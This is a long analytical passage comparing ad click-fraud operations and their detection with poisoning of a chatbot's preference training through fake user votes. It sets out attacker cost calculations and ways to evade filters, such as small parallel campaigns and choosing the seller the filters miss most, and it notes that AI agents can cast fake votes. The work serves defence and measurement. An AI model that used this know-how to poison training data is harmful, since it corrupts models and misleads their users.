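
Estimates of Methbot's income show how unreliable fraud figures can be. Krebs on Security reported that White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot, estimated its income at $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day by multiplying the number of views it could fake by a typical price. The Department of Justice put the victims' total payments at just over $7 million, which is less than three days' income at the lower estimate. The court case may not have covered every payment, but the White Ops estimate would also be too high if advertisers didn't pay for every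 view Methbot could fake.

White Ops and Google were still assessing Methbot when they noticed another operation, which they named 3ve (pronounced "Eve"). It looked like an ordinary small botnet until 2017, when it grew rapidly. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) describes three connected operations that together used over a million internet addresses. Some came from infected home computers, and others were unused corporate addresses the operators had hijacked. When networks blocked one set of addresses, the operators moved to another.

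They could also test different approaches side by side, and they quickly changed their code after each spike in activity. Their malware checked for security tools before it ran and accepted commands only on certain internet providers and in certain places, so researchers could not at first get it to work on their own machines.

### Household devices and AI agents

More recent operations have used real people's devices. Some phone apps replay their users' genuine clicks, the problem that Nagaraja and Shah's timing method addresses. BADBOX 2.0 used cheap Android TV boxes, tablets and projectors, some sold with the malware already installed. The security company HUMAN, formerly White Ops, found the operation while monitoring what remained of an earlier network, and announced in March 2025 that the malware had infected more than a million devices. Google closed publisher accounts linked to the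 operation and sued its unnamed operators in July, when it estimated the number of infected devices at over ten million. Blocking home IP addresses would also have blocked the families who owned the devices.

Zhukov needed a team of programmers to make his servers behave like people. AI assistants can now get past CAPTCHAs for people with no technical skill, and Westwood's AI respondent could pass for a person in surveys. AI agents that can use a web browser became widely available in 2025, and they can also write a different, sensible prompt for every fake vote, which click-fraud software never had to do.

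Honest people use agents too, so asking whether a visitor is human is less useful. If someone's assistant clicks on an ad while shopping for them and then buys the product, the advertiser has received what it paid for. Votes are simpler, because a vote that an agent casts on its own judgement is not a human preference even if its owner is honest. A developer can leave that vote out of training without deciding whether anyone meant to cheat.

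Advertising has also begun to face a training problem. In *AI is scaling a billion-dollar fraud problem, and you're the victim*, Tison points out that software now decides where many ads appear, based on which placements produce clicks and sales. If some of those clicks and sales are fake, the software learns to buy more of the placements that produced them. Tison offers little direct evidence and works for a company that sells fraud protection, but the mechanism is close to poisoned feedback.

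### What filters achieved and what arrests achieved

| Operation | What defenders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hired clickers and simple scripts | Networks improved their filters | By 2014 networks could detect them easily |
| Clickbot.A, 2006 | Google marked its clicks as invalid | Advertisers did not have to pay for them |
| ZeroAccess, December 2013 | Microsoft and Europol took down its control servers | Fraud resumed within hours, stopped the next day and restarted in March 2014 |
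| Methbot, December 2016 | White Ops published its internet addresses | The scheme ended that month |
| 3ve, 2017 to 2018 | Networks blocked its addresses | The operators found new ones |
| 3ve, late 2018 | Investigators took over domains, searched servers and seized bank accounts, and police made arrests | Traffic fell almost to zero within 18 hours |

Filters protected advertisers during an attack but left the attacker free to try something else. Seizing servers stopped the fraud itself, though sometimes only briefly. The ZeroAccess botnet recovered because its infected computers could also pass instructions to one another, which let its operators send them the addresses of new servers. The next day, the operators sent out software that stopped the fraud and contained the words "WHITE FLAG". The botnet restarted in March but no longer hijacked searches. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud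 Botnet Back In Action Again* reported that it returned again, on a smaller scale, after six months of inactivity.

The 3ve case is the best evidence for combining methods. Google and White Ops wrote that technical measures alone had not always stopped fraudsters from returning, so they worked with law enforcement. SC Magazine's *FBI swats down massive botnet fueled ad fraud operation* reported that the authorities took over 23 domains, searched 89 servers and seized international bank accounts. But the 18-hour figure covers only the immediate effect, and five of the eight people charged over 3ve and Methbot were still at large when UPI (2018) reported the charges.

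Prosecution is also slow. Police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria nearly two years after Methbot stopped, a jury convicted him in 2021, and he received a ten-year sentence that November. The threat of prison may still deter others. AdExchanger's *Bots Are Hot, But Publishers And Advertisers Are Cold* describes a meeting around 2013 where executives complained that fraudsters ran little risk of any penalty.

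Networks can make fraud less profitable without waiting for police action. Tuzhilin reported that Google tried to investigate suspicious publishers before paying them. By 2018, Google and the companies that sold ad space were working together to refund advertisers for invalid traffic found up to 30 days after the monthly bill (Bjorke, 2018, *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the "3ve" ad fraud operation*).

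### Weaker networks, secret rules and public rules

In 2006, Google aimed to make fraud so unrewarding that rational cheats would go to "weaker links" elsewhere. Clickbot.A roughly followed this pattern by working through second-tier search engines. Moving the fraud helped Google but did not necessarily reduce the total amount.

A headphone seller who fails to manipulate Fern's thumbs votes can target its follow-up messages, a public dataset or a smaller chatbot instead. If Fern's developer later downloads data from that smaller chatbot, the fake votes will reach Fern anyway, so developers have a reason to share details of campaigns. Google and White Ops worked with more than a dozen other companies to understand 3ve, because each saw only part of it.

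Detection rules work less well once attackers learn them, so Google kept its rules secret. During the 3ve investigation, Google and White Ops also hid how much they knew so that the operators would carry on and reveal more. Daswani and Stoppelman similarly argue for leaving a botnet running while the ad network quietly cancels its clicks, because if the network shuts down the control server, the operator can switch to a spare.

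Fern's developer can leave a suspicious group of accounts open, exclude their votes from training and record what they do next. This is safe only if the developer can also recognise the group's new accounts.

Ads.txt is a rule that works even though everyone can read it. Each website publishes a file listing the companies allowed to sell its ad space, and buyers can refuse offers from anyone else. In early 2018, 80% of the ad space that 3ve offered came from sellers not on the relevant list. Enforcing the rule everywhere would have blocked those offers, though 3ve's operators might then have tried harder to become authorised sellers.

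Secrecy matters for rules that infer intent from behaviour, because attackers who know the rules can change their behaviour. It matters less for rules that require something an attacker cannot easily fake or that limit what anyone can do. Fern's developer can announce that it counts one vote per account on each subject, or that it trains only on votes about prompts it chose. It should keep secret which typing patterns or combinations of accounts it treats as suspicious.

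### How fast a poisoner can learn

A click fraudster can see from his earnings whether a method works, and most networks settle their accounts within weeks. The headphone seller has to cast the votes, wait for Fern's next monthly release and ask Fern several hundred questions to measure any change. If nothing has changed, the seller can't tell whether a filter removed the votes, honest users' votes outweighed them or the training had little effect.

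Suppose each new method has a 10% chance of working. One attempt a month gives the seller a 72% chance of at least one success in a year. But the seller can try five methods at once, each on a different product, which makes 15 attempts in three months and a 79% chance of at least one success. If each attempt needs 60 accounts at $0.26 each, the phone checks for all five cost only $78 a month. Slow releases delay attackers much less when they can run tests in parallel, although using more accounts also leaves more evidence.

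An attacker can practice on an open model without risk of detection and learn which kinds of prompts and votes change a model, as Hillel and colleagues did in their experiments with Zephyr-7B. Practice is less useful for choosing exact records, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most effective ones differed greatly between models. The attacker also learns nothing about Fern's filters this way.

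Some attackers need to succeed only once. A person betting on a leaderboard needs the right ranking on one day, and insecure code can stay in a company's software after the developer corrects the model. But the headphone seller needs a lasting effect. If Fern's developer starts each month's training from the same base model, the seller has to get past the defences every month. If each model builds on the last, one successful campaign may influence several releases.

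Seizing payments won't help much, because the seller's profit comes from ordinary headphone sales. The developer can see which brand benefits, though, while investigators had to work out who was behind 3ve. The developer still shouldn't punish a brand automatically, because a rival could cast obvious fake votes for brand B to get it into trouble. Tuzhilin's list of sources of invalid clicks includes people trying to do this to an innocent publisher.

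The defenders also learn slowly, because they have few confirmed attacks to study. Fern's developer may see none for years, then face one that the attacker has rehearsed. The contest between attackers and defenders will probably most resemble click fraud at companies that retrain within hours, or if a business starts selling fake votes to many customers. Such a business would learn from every order, but it would also reuse accounts and leave payment records.

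### A maintenance routine

Each time Google's staff worked out why the filters had missed an attack, they could change a threshold, add a condition, build a new filter or remove one that did little. They tested each new filter before using it. Fern's developer could adopt a similar schedule:

| When | What to review | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before each monthly training run | Votes by subject, new accounts, and the number of votes each filter removed | Investigate large changes and postpone training on the affected subjects |
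| After each release | Fake votes that the filters missed but reviewers or model tests found | Change the filters and run the new versions on stored votes from earlier months |
| Every three months | A random sample of accounts that no filter flagged, and current prices for fake accounts | Retrain classifiers and tighten limits if accounts have become cheaper |
| Every year, and before adding any feedback feature | The list of entry points, and what each filter catches that others miss | Restrict risky entry points and remove filters that harm honest users for little gain |

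The random sample matters because reviewers who see only flagged accounts cannot discover what the filters miss. Google did something similar with randomly chosen publishers. Running new filters on old votes can reveal that a campaign began months before anyone noticed it, which helps identify the models it may have affected.

Some changes should prompt a review straight away:

- **A filter suddenly catches far fewer votes.** Suppose a filter that removed 60 votes for headphone B each month now removes five. If B's share of the remaining votes stays at 40%, the seller has probably given up. If it rises to 50%, the seller has probably found a way past the filter.
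- **The share of votes removed never changes.** Google and White Ops advise advertisers to expect their measured fraud rate to vary, because traffic does. A constant rate may mean that a filter is removing a fixed slice of honest votes.
- **New accounts multiply.** Clickbot.A grew a thousandfold in a month, so a yearly review would have missed its whole expansion.
- **The developer changes the system.** A shorter training cycle gives attackers faster results, and a leaked rule tells them what to avoid.
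- **Attackers get a better tool.** When a new AI agent can use Fern's website, the developer should try it against its own checks that week.

Many alarms will be false. Pearce and colleagues looked for sources whose clicks collapsed after the ZeroAccess takedown, but honest sources often collapsed too, for instance because an advertiser's budget had run out. They had to combine the timing with evidence that the clicks came from infected computers, which left 54 sources they could identify with confidence. They also warned that such large day-to-day changes make it risky to rely on a classifier trained on past data. Fern's developer should therefore check a sudden change in headphone votes against other evidence, such as account links, before treating it as an attack.

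The AI developer can also use one or two signals only for monitoring, never to remove votes. An attacker who experiments with different votes learns only about the checks that affect the result, so these signals may keep working after the attacker has learned to avoid the filters.

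## Measuring how much fake feedback gets through

A developer needs to know how many fake votes get past its defences, but its filters record only the votes they catch. Advertising networks have the same problem, and most of their published figures describe the fakes they found.

### Two Google figures that are not miss rates

The miss rate is

fake records that got through / all fake records.

In 2007 Google published two figures that might seem to show how many invalid clicks it missed. It had marked less than 10% of all clicks as invalid in every quarter since 2002. Invalid clicks that it found only after an advertiser complained made up less than 0.02% of all clicks.

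Google's two published figures, for clicks removed by filters and clicks found through complaints, are not enough to work out how many fake clicks the filters miss. Suppose the filters remove 900 of every 10,000 clicks and complaints reveal two more. A miss rate of two in 902, or 0.2%, assumes that all 900 were fake and that complaints revealed every miss. But the 900 include the second click of every double-click, and Google wrote that provable fraud attempts were a small minority of the clicks it marked invalid. The two leave out any fake click that no advertiser noticed and reported, or that Google didn't agree was fake. If 300 of the 900 were fake and another 200 fakes got through without a complaint, the filters would have missed 202 of 502 fakes, or 40%.

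Outsiders can also change the first figure. In Google's example, someone aims $1 million worth of clicks at an advertiser with a budget of $10 a day. The filters remove the clicks and the advertiser loses nothing, but the share of invalid clicks across the network rises. Google considered the second figure a better measure of harm and compared it to the spam that reaches an inbox. But people can recognize spam in their inbox, while a well-disguised fake click looks like a visitor who decided not to buy.

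According to Google, outside consultants greatly overcounted fake clicks for advertisers. Its engineers examined reports from the three firms behind most of the last 100 reports advertisers had sent in. The firms counted visits to a page on the advertiser's site instead of clicks on the ad. If a visitor looked around the site and pressed the back button, the page could load again and the consultant would count another click. One widely used firm could also count clicks on Yahoo's ads as clicks on Google's.

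In one case, a consultant reported 1,278 fraudulent clicks, but only 850 appeared as clicks in Google's logs. In another, 5.1% of the supposedly fraudulent clicks led to a sale or other useful action, compared with 5.8% of the advertiser's clicks overall. If fake clicks never led to these actions and genuine ones did so at the overall rate, about 88% of the supposedly fraudulent clicks were genuine.

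The consultants had a reason to overstate fraud, and Google had a financial reason to understate it, since Google valued each percentage point of clicks it threw out at more than $100 million a year. Google's objections are specific and plausible, but advertisers could not check them because only Google had the full logs.

Published rates of invalid ad traffic still depend on who measures them and which traffic they include. TAG (2026), an advertising industry group, reported that 0.32% of traffic was invalid in the ordinary ad space it analysed from early 2026. Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* gives a worldwide figure of 20.64%, about 65 times as high, based on 105.7 billion ad views. Both figures could be right for the traffic examined, but they don't show how much invalid traffic the detectors missed.

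### Ads shown to known bots

To measure a miss rate directly, a tester needs traffic that is known to be fake. Researchers have run such tests for years. Fortune (2015) described one in which Google caught many fake views of YouTube ads but missed a large number and charged advertisers for ads that only bots had seen.

Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published in March 2025, used records from three programs that visit websites for harmless reasons, such as archiving pages or looking for security threats. No person made any of the visits, so every ad in the records went to a bot.

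One of the programs, run by HTTP Archive, is a declared bot, which means that it identifies itself as a bot whenever it requests a page. Its identifier has been on the advertising industry's standard list since 2013, and it operates from Google's data centres. A filter can recognise it by checking the list. Yet a tool from the ad-checking company Integral Ad Science (IAS) labelled it human 16% of the time in a sample from 2022 to 2024. (The summary of the Adalytics report says 17%.)

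The same tool labelled a second program, the security scanner URLScan, human 77% of the time in a sample covering more than 1,200 websites. URLScan is harder to recognise because it usually presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. The tool's labels could also be inconsistent within a single page visit. During one visit, it labelled URLScan a bot 40 times and human 17 times.

Integral Ad Science (IAS) called the claims unsubstantiated and misleading. Even if the percentages are right, they apply only to two harmless bots on websites that used this tool. They don't show how well IAS catches bots built for fraud, or how many ads go to bots overall. Adalytics states that it makes no claim in its report about the size of the problem.

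Adalytics also showed examples of bots receiving ads from companies that seemed to be customers of DoubleVerify, a competitor of IAS. DoubleVerify (2025) replied that the report had examined the wrong stage. A company can filter out bots before the advertiser bids for the ad space, so the ad never appears, or afterwards, by removing the bot's view from the bill. Industry standards require the later filtering, so an ad shown to a bot doesn't necessarily cost the advertiser anything.

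DoubleVerify checked all 115 examples that the report had linked to it:

| What DoubleVerify found | Examples |
|---|---|
| No sign that it had measured the ad | 62 |
| It had measured the ad and caught the bot after the bid | 43 |
| Records too old to check | 10 |

It added that more than 90% of the report's examples involved URLScan, which is not a declared bot. The Media Rating Council, which had accredited DoubleVerify and IAS, also objected that Adalytics had looked only at filtering before the bid (MediaPost, *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*). When DoubleVerify sued, Adalytics told the court that its report covered only that stage and did not assess any company's overall effectiveness (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*).

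Catching 43 out of 43 is a good result but weak evidence of a very low miss rate. A detector that misses 6% of bots would still have a 7% chance of catching 43 in a row. These examples were not a random sample either, and DoubleVerify checked its own work. DoubleVerify also reports that declared bots account for less than 0.03% of ad views when customers use pre-bid filtering. Like Google's figures, this is a share of all traffic and includes only the bots that the company itself recognises.

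The later stage matters most for a chatbot developer, because a fake vote cannot change the model until the developer trains on it. Adalytics' percentages therefore cannot be used directly as a miss rate for fake feedback.

The reasons a filter might miss an obvious bot do apply to AI feedback. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* gathered explanations from more than a dozen people in the industry, most of them anonymous. Some thought ad platforms had not passed the bot's identifier to the company doing the checking. A former IAS employee claimed IAS had run its bot detection on only half of the traffic. A bot-detection expert thought sampling could not explain such inconsistent results over three years and blamed the technology itself.

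If a feedback filter catches 90% of the fake votes it examines but examines only half of all fake votes, its overall recall is 45%. It will also do worse than expected if another part of the system deletes the IP addresses before the filter runs. Developers should therefore test the whole pipeline, not just the filter.

### Bots sold as undetectable

*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors against bots designed to evade detection. The researchers set up a website and bought visits to it from 20 sellers, who advertised their traffic as real or organic. They gave each seller a different web address containing a random string and ignored visits to any other address, so they knew that every recorded visit was fake and who had sold it.

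Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, checked each of the 507,080 visits from September to November 2023. DataDome caught 55.44% and BotD caught 47.07%. The companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%.

Both the advertised and the measured figures could be true. Accuracy is the share of all visits that a detector labels correctly, including those from real people. If bots like these made up 2% of a website's traffic, DataDome could miss 45% of them and still be right about 99.1% of all visits, as long as it labeled every human visit correctly. A developer should therefore ask a filter company for its recall and false positive rate, and what kinds of fakes it used to measure them.

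The averages also hide large differences between sellers:

| Seller | Visits | DataDome missed | BotD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 121,500 | 44% | 72% |
| Third largest | 54,746 | 75% | 10% |
| Seventh largest | 28,940 | 3% | 40% |
| Smallest | 382 | 97% | 97% |

An attacker who tries several sellers and stays with the best one can do far better than the average suggests.

The researchers improved both detectors by adding rules that look for impossible combinations of details, such as a supposed iPhone that reported the wrong number of touch points. The new rules raised the share of bots caught to 77% for DataDome and 71% for BotD. The rules also flagged about 3% of 2,206 visits from students, and every visit made with the privacy browser Tor. When the researchers wrote the rules from 80% of the bot traffic and tested them on the rest, the results hardly changed. But if the same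 sellers supplied the traffic in both parts, we can infer little from this test about how well the rules would work against a new seller.

These results apply to bots sold in 2023 to inflate website traffic, which only had to load a page. A bot that votes on a chatbot's answers also has to open an account and write a prompt, which gives the developer more evidence for detecting it.

An earlier test had a worse result. According to Adalytics, the researcher Shailin Dhar reported in 2017 that IAS caught only 17% of the bot traffic he bought for his own website.

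### Likes that outlast the accounts

Fake likes and comments resemble fake votes more closely than page visits do, because they come from accounts and express approval. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes how the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought about 99,000 fake comments, likes, shares and views between September and November 2025, for posts it had created on seven platforms. The Centre traced these to 30,011 accounts, then checked what the platforms had removed.

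| Platform | Fake engagement still online after four weeks | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 4% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by closing a fake account but leaving its old votes in the training data.

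When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of those reported within five days. In the centre's first test, in 2019, more than 95% of reported accounts were still active three weeks later (NATO StratCom COE). In 2025, TikTok removed the fake activity on the posts that the researchers showed it, but left it on the other posts.

The table's percentages of fake engagement still online may overstate how much the platforms failed to detect. A platform might recognise a fake like and ignore it when recommending posts, without deleting it, and the researchers could see only what remained visible. The test also covered the cheap, mass-produced engagement that these sellers offer, which is probably easier to detect than a headphone company's 30 carefully run accounts.

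### What 90% recall leaves behind

In the direct tests, recall ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Suppose a developer has a fairly good filter, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and collects a million feedback records, of which 1,000 are fake.

| | Fake records | Honest records |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 900 | 9,990 |
| Left for training | 100 | 989,010 |

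The developer discards eleven honest records for every fake one, but this removes only 1% of its honest feedback. That loss is probably acceptable unless it falls mainly on one group, such as people who share an internet address.

Even after the poisoning rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the remaining fake votes can reverse a result. If all 100 of them favour headphone B, it wins by 220 votes to 180, although honest voters preferred headphone A by 180 to 120.

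An attacker who knows the recall can work backwards. If s fake votes must survive and the filter catches a share r, the attacker has to submit

s / (1 − r).

To get 100 fake submissions past the detector, an attacker needs to send 1,000 at 90% recall and 10,000 at 99%. At 55% recall, about what DataDome achieved against the bought bots, the attacker needs only about 220.

The price depends on what each account costs. The table assumes one vote per account.

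| What each account needs | 1,000 submissions (90% recall) | 10,000 submissions (99% recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Login through a bought Instagram account, €0.008 | €8 | €80 |
| US phone check, $0.26 | $260 | $2,600 |
| Japanese phone check, $4.93 | $4,930 | $49,300 |
| One month's subscription, $20 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The Instagram price comes from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who found VKontakte accounts were the most expensive, at €0.715. The phone and subscription prices are those used earlier for Fern.

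The number 100 is only an example. It matches how many votes changed a model's choice of headlines in *LLM Hypnosis*, but other experiments needed from 90 labels to many thousands. The calculation also assumes that the filter's recall stays the same however many votes the attacker sends, but 10,000 votes about headphones in a month that normally has 300 would be obvious to anyone who counted votes by subject.

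### When the votes in a campaign are caught together

The formula also assumes independent detection, so catching one fake vote doesn't make the filter more likely to catch the next. This is reasonable if the filter judges each vote separately and the votes have little in common, but wrong for a defence that looks for linked accounts, because finding a few can expose the rest.

Suppose a defence finds 90% of campaigns and removes every vote in them, but removes nothing from the other 10%. Campaigns of 1,000 votes would then leave an average of 100 votes each, although any single campaign would leave either none or all 1,000.

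The attacker therefore has no reason to send 1,000 votes at once. A campaign of 100 votes has the same 10% chance of success and costs $26 in US phone checks instead of $260. If it fails, the attacker can try again with new accounts. The table compares what an attacker would need for a 95% chance of getting at least 100 votes through in a single training run.

| Recall | Filter judges each vote separately | Defence removes whole campaigns |
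|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 1,170 votes, $304 | 29 campaigns of 100 votes, $754 |
| 99% | About 11,800 votes, $3,070 | 299 campaigns of 100 votes, $7,770 |

(The numbers in the middle column are higher than 1,000 and 10,000 because the attacker needs a margin for bad luck.)

Removing whole campaigns makes reliable success about two and a half times as expensive, which is not much of an obstacle, but the delay may matter more. If the attacker tries one campaign in each of Fern's monthly training runs, 29 attempts take more than two years and 299 take about 25 years. The attacker could run all 29 in one month, but the developer might then recognise 29 groups of accounts promoting the same headphone as one large campaign. An attacker willing to gamble might still accept a 10% chance of success for $26.

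The campaigns may not be independent either. In the tests with bought bots, the bots differed mainly in who had sold them. If a defence always catches nine of ten ways of producing fake votes and never catches the tenth, its average recall is 90%. But its recall is zero against an attacker who finds the tenth way, and that attacker needs only 100 votes and can use the method every month until the developer notices.

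### Money lost and answers changed

If an advertising network halves the number of fake clicks it misses, advertisers lose about half as much money. Halving the number of fake votes that get through may not improve a model's answers in proportion, because the model responds to the balance of votes.

In the headphone example, 180 honest users prefer A and 120 prefer B. Let f be the number of fake votes for B that survive. If A and B start out equally likely and training reaches the best model under the objective described earlier, the odds that the model recommends B over A are

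((120 + f) / 180)^(1/β).

The ratio in brackets is the balance of the votes. As before, a small β exaggerates this balance. With β = 0.1, the model raises the ratio to the tenth power.

The table shows what happens when somebody submits 1,000 fakes and the filter judges each one separately. The advertiser in the third column pays $10 a click.

| Recall | Fakes that survive | Advertiser's loss | How often the model recommends B |
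|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | $5,000 | Over 99% |
| 80% | 200 | $2,000 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 100 | $1,000 | 88% |
| 94% | 60 | $600 | 50% |
| 97% | 30 | $300 | 14% |
| 99% | 10 | $100 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | $0 | 2% |

Raising recall from 50% to 80% would save the advertiser $3,000 but barely change the model. Raising it from 90% to 97% would save only $700 but switch the model from usually recommending B to usually recommending A.

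The training determines how sharp this change is. With β = 1, B's share of recommendations would rise gradually from 40% with no surviving fakes to 55% with 100. The experiments on poisoned feedback don't show which pattern is more common in practice. Rando and Tramèr's trigger didn't work on their language model until about 5% of the records were poisoned, which looks like a threshold. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the first 1% of reversed labels caused most of the damage, so any threshold was below 1%.

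A developer should therefore decide how many undetected fake votes it can tolerate on a subject, then work out the recall it needs. Tolerating 30 on headphones requires a recall of 97% against 1,000 fake votes and 99.7% against 10,000. Hardly any detector in the direct tests came close to 99.7%, so the developer would also need to limit how far a sudden group of votes can move the result.

### Running fake campaigns against one's own system

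To measure its miss rate, a developer could review a random sample of the votes that the filter let through. This can reveal a common type of fake, but in this example only 100 of the 989,110 remaining records are fake. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one fake, and might not recognise it.

It is much easier to plant fakes and count how many survive, as Venugopalan and colleagues did with their 20 web addresses. Fern's developer could hire a small team to attack it, separate from the people who build the filters. A test might go like this:

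1. The team chooses a goal, such as making Fern recommend headphone B, and several ways to pursue it. These could include simple scripts, AI agents, bought accounts and hired people with their own phones.
2. It opens the accounts and casts the votes through Fern's ordinary website, and keeps a secret list of every account and vote.
3. The filters and reviewers work as usual, without knowing when a test is taking place.
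4. Just before training, the team compares its list with the remaining data and counts the survivors.
5. The developer removes every vote on the list from the data for the public model.
6. It trains two private copies of the model, one with the surviving fakes and one without, and compares their answers about headphones.

The last step shows whether the fake votes that got through changed the model's answers. Twenty votes that change the answers are more worrying than 200 that change nothing. The team should also test the slower routes, for instance by asking a few contractors to falsify an agreed set of labels.

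Counting at every stage shows which defences do the work. Suppose the team attempts 1,000 votes:

| Stage | Votes that get past it | Share stopped at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phone check | 800 | 20% |
| Automatic filters | 300 | 63% |
| Search for linked accounts | 90 | 70% |

The whole pipeline stops 91% of fake votes, although no single stage stops more than 70%. The developer cannot calculate the overall figure by multiplying results from separate tests of each stage. The fake votes that get past the filters are likely to be the best disguised, so the search for linked accounts may catch a smaller share of them than of ordinary fakes.

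A thousand planted votes may also provide much less evidence than they seem to. If the defence usually catches either all of a campaign or none of it, each campaign counts as one observation, however many votes it contains. If the developer catches 18 of 20 campaigns, its recall is probably between 68% and 99%. It would have to catch 29 in a row to be 95% confident that its recall is above 90%, and 299 in a row to be equally confident that it is above 99%. Few developers will run 299 campaigns, so claims of 99% recall deserve suspicion.

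The developer should also report the results for each attack method separately. If it catches all ten campaigns that used scripts and eight of the ten that used hired people, its 90% average overstates how well it would catch a sensible attacker, who will hire people.

To measure false positives, the developer needs votes it knows are honest. Venugopalan and colleagues got theirs by giving students a private web address. Fern's developer could invite people whose identities it has confirmed. It should include people whose votes the filter is most likely to flag wrongly, such as headphone enthusiasts, a school class and speakers of a small language. If it collects 300 such votes and the filter removes none, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1%.

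Planted campaigns have two drawbacks. First, buying fake accounts funds the people who sell them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that one seller of fake engagement received an estimated $265,000 in two years. A developer can avoid funding sellers by using its own phones and staff, but the test will then be less realistic. Second, the team can test only the attacks it thinks of, so the results give little evidence of how much fake feedback would get through if attackers used a new method.

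Test results also go out of date. The average share of fake accounts that social media platforms removed rose from 13% in the centre's 2024 test to 50% in 2025, and a better attack could lower it again just as quickly. Fern's developer should repeat the test every few months and after any large change to its filters.

### Who should do the measuring

In advertising, almost everyone who measures fraud has money at stake in the answer.

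| Who measures | What they can see | Why the result may be biased |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | A bad result could delay a release or embarrass the company |
| A company that sells the developer its filter | The records it checks | A good result helps it keep the contract |
| A company that sells a rival filter | Only its own test votes | A bad result may win it the contract |
| An accreditation body | Whatever the developer shows its auditors | A failure suggests that it should not have given its approval |
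| An independent auditor | Whatever the contract allows | It may want the developer to hire it again |

Advertisers pay DoubleVerify for each thousand ads it measures (Rijo 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*), so it earns the same fee whether it catches a bot or misses it, although customers may leave if they learn about the misses. IAS sells its services to advertisers and publishers, and Adalytics notes that IAS's revenue from publishers was $15.7 million in the first quarter of 2024. A publisher can lose income when IAS flags one of its visitors.

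A company that arranges an outside audit of itself can also have a conflict of interest. Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*, reports that BidSwitch offers free audits of the ad space it is paid to pass from sellers to buyers. The audits are optional, so a seller that expects a bad result can decline. AI developers could do the same if their audits were voluntary.

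Adalytics is not neutral either, since it sells a service that competes with DoubleVerify's. DoubleVerify sued it for false advertising and defamation, among other things. On 27 April 2026 a federal court in Maryland found most of the claims plausible enough to proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). The court has not decided whether the report was misleading.

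The ruling still matters to anyone who wants to publish a miss rate. Adalytics's report warned broadly against drawing conclusions about fault or scale, but the court found the warnings insufficient because they did not specifically reject the suggestion that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for ads shown to bots. DoubleVerify also alleges that Adalytics sent a draft to journalists without asking it for comment. An auditor of feedback pipelines should state exactly which stage it tested and let the developer correct factual errors before publication. It also needs a contract that protects its right to publish, because the threat of a lawsuit could otherwise discourage it from reporting a bad result.

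The auditor and the developer should agree on definitions before the test begins, because much of the argument between Adalytics and DoubleVerify was about what counted as a failure. For feedback, a sensible rule is to count a fake vote as caught if the developer removes it before any model trains on it. Planted votes also avoid the common dispute over intent, because the auditor knows why it cast each one. The Media Rating Council doesn't use the word "fraud" because people can't always tell what someone intended (Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025)).

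It is probably best for the developer to run frequent tests and for an outside auditor to run its own campaigns about once a year. The auditor should not sell filters, and its fee should be the same whatever it finds. It needs access to the stored votes because, as the dispute between Google and the consultants shows, outsiders can establish little without the logs. The developer could ask the auditor to omit details that would help an attacker, such as a filter's thresholds, but could not ask it to omit the results.

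The developer should publish the number of campaigns for each method, how many it caught before training, and the share of known honest votes it removed. It should also compare the number of fake votes that got through with the number of honest votes on the same subject.
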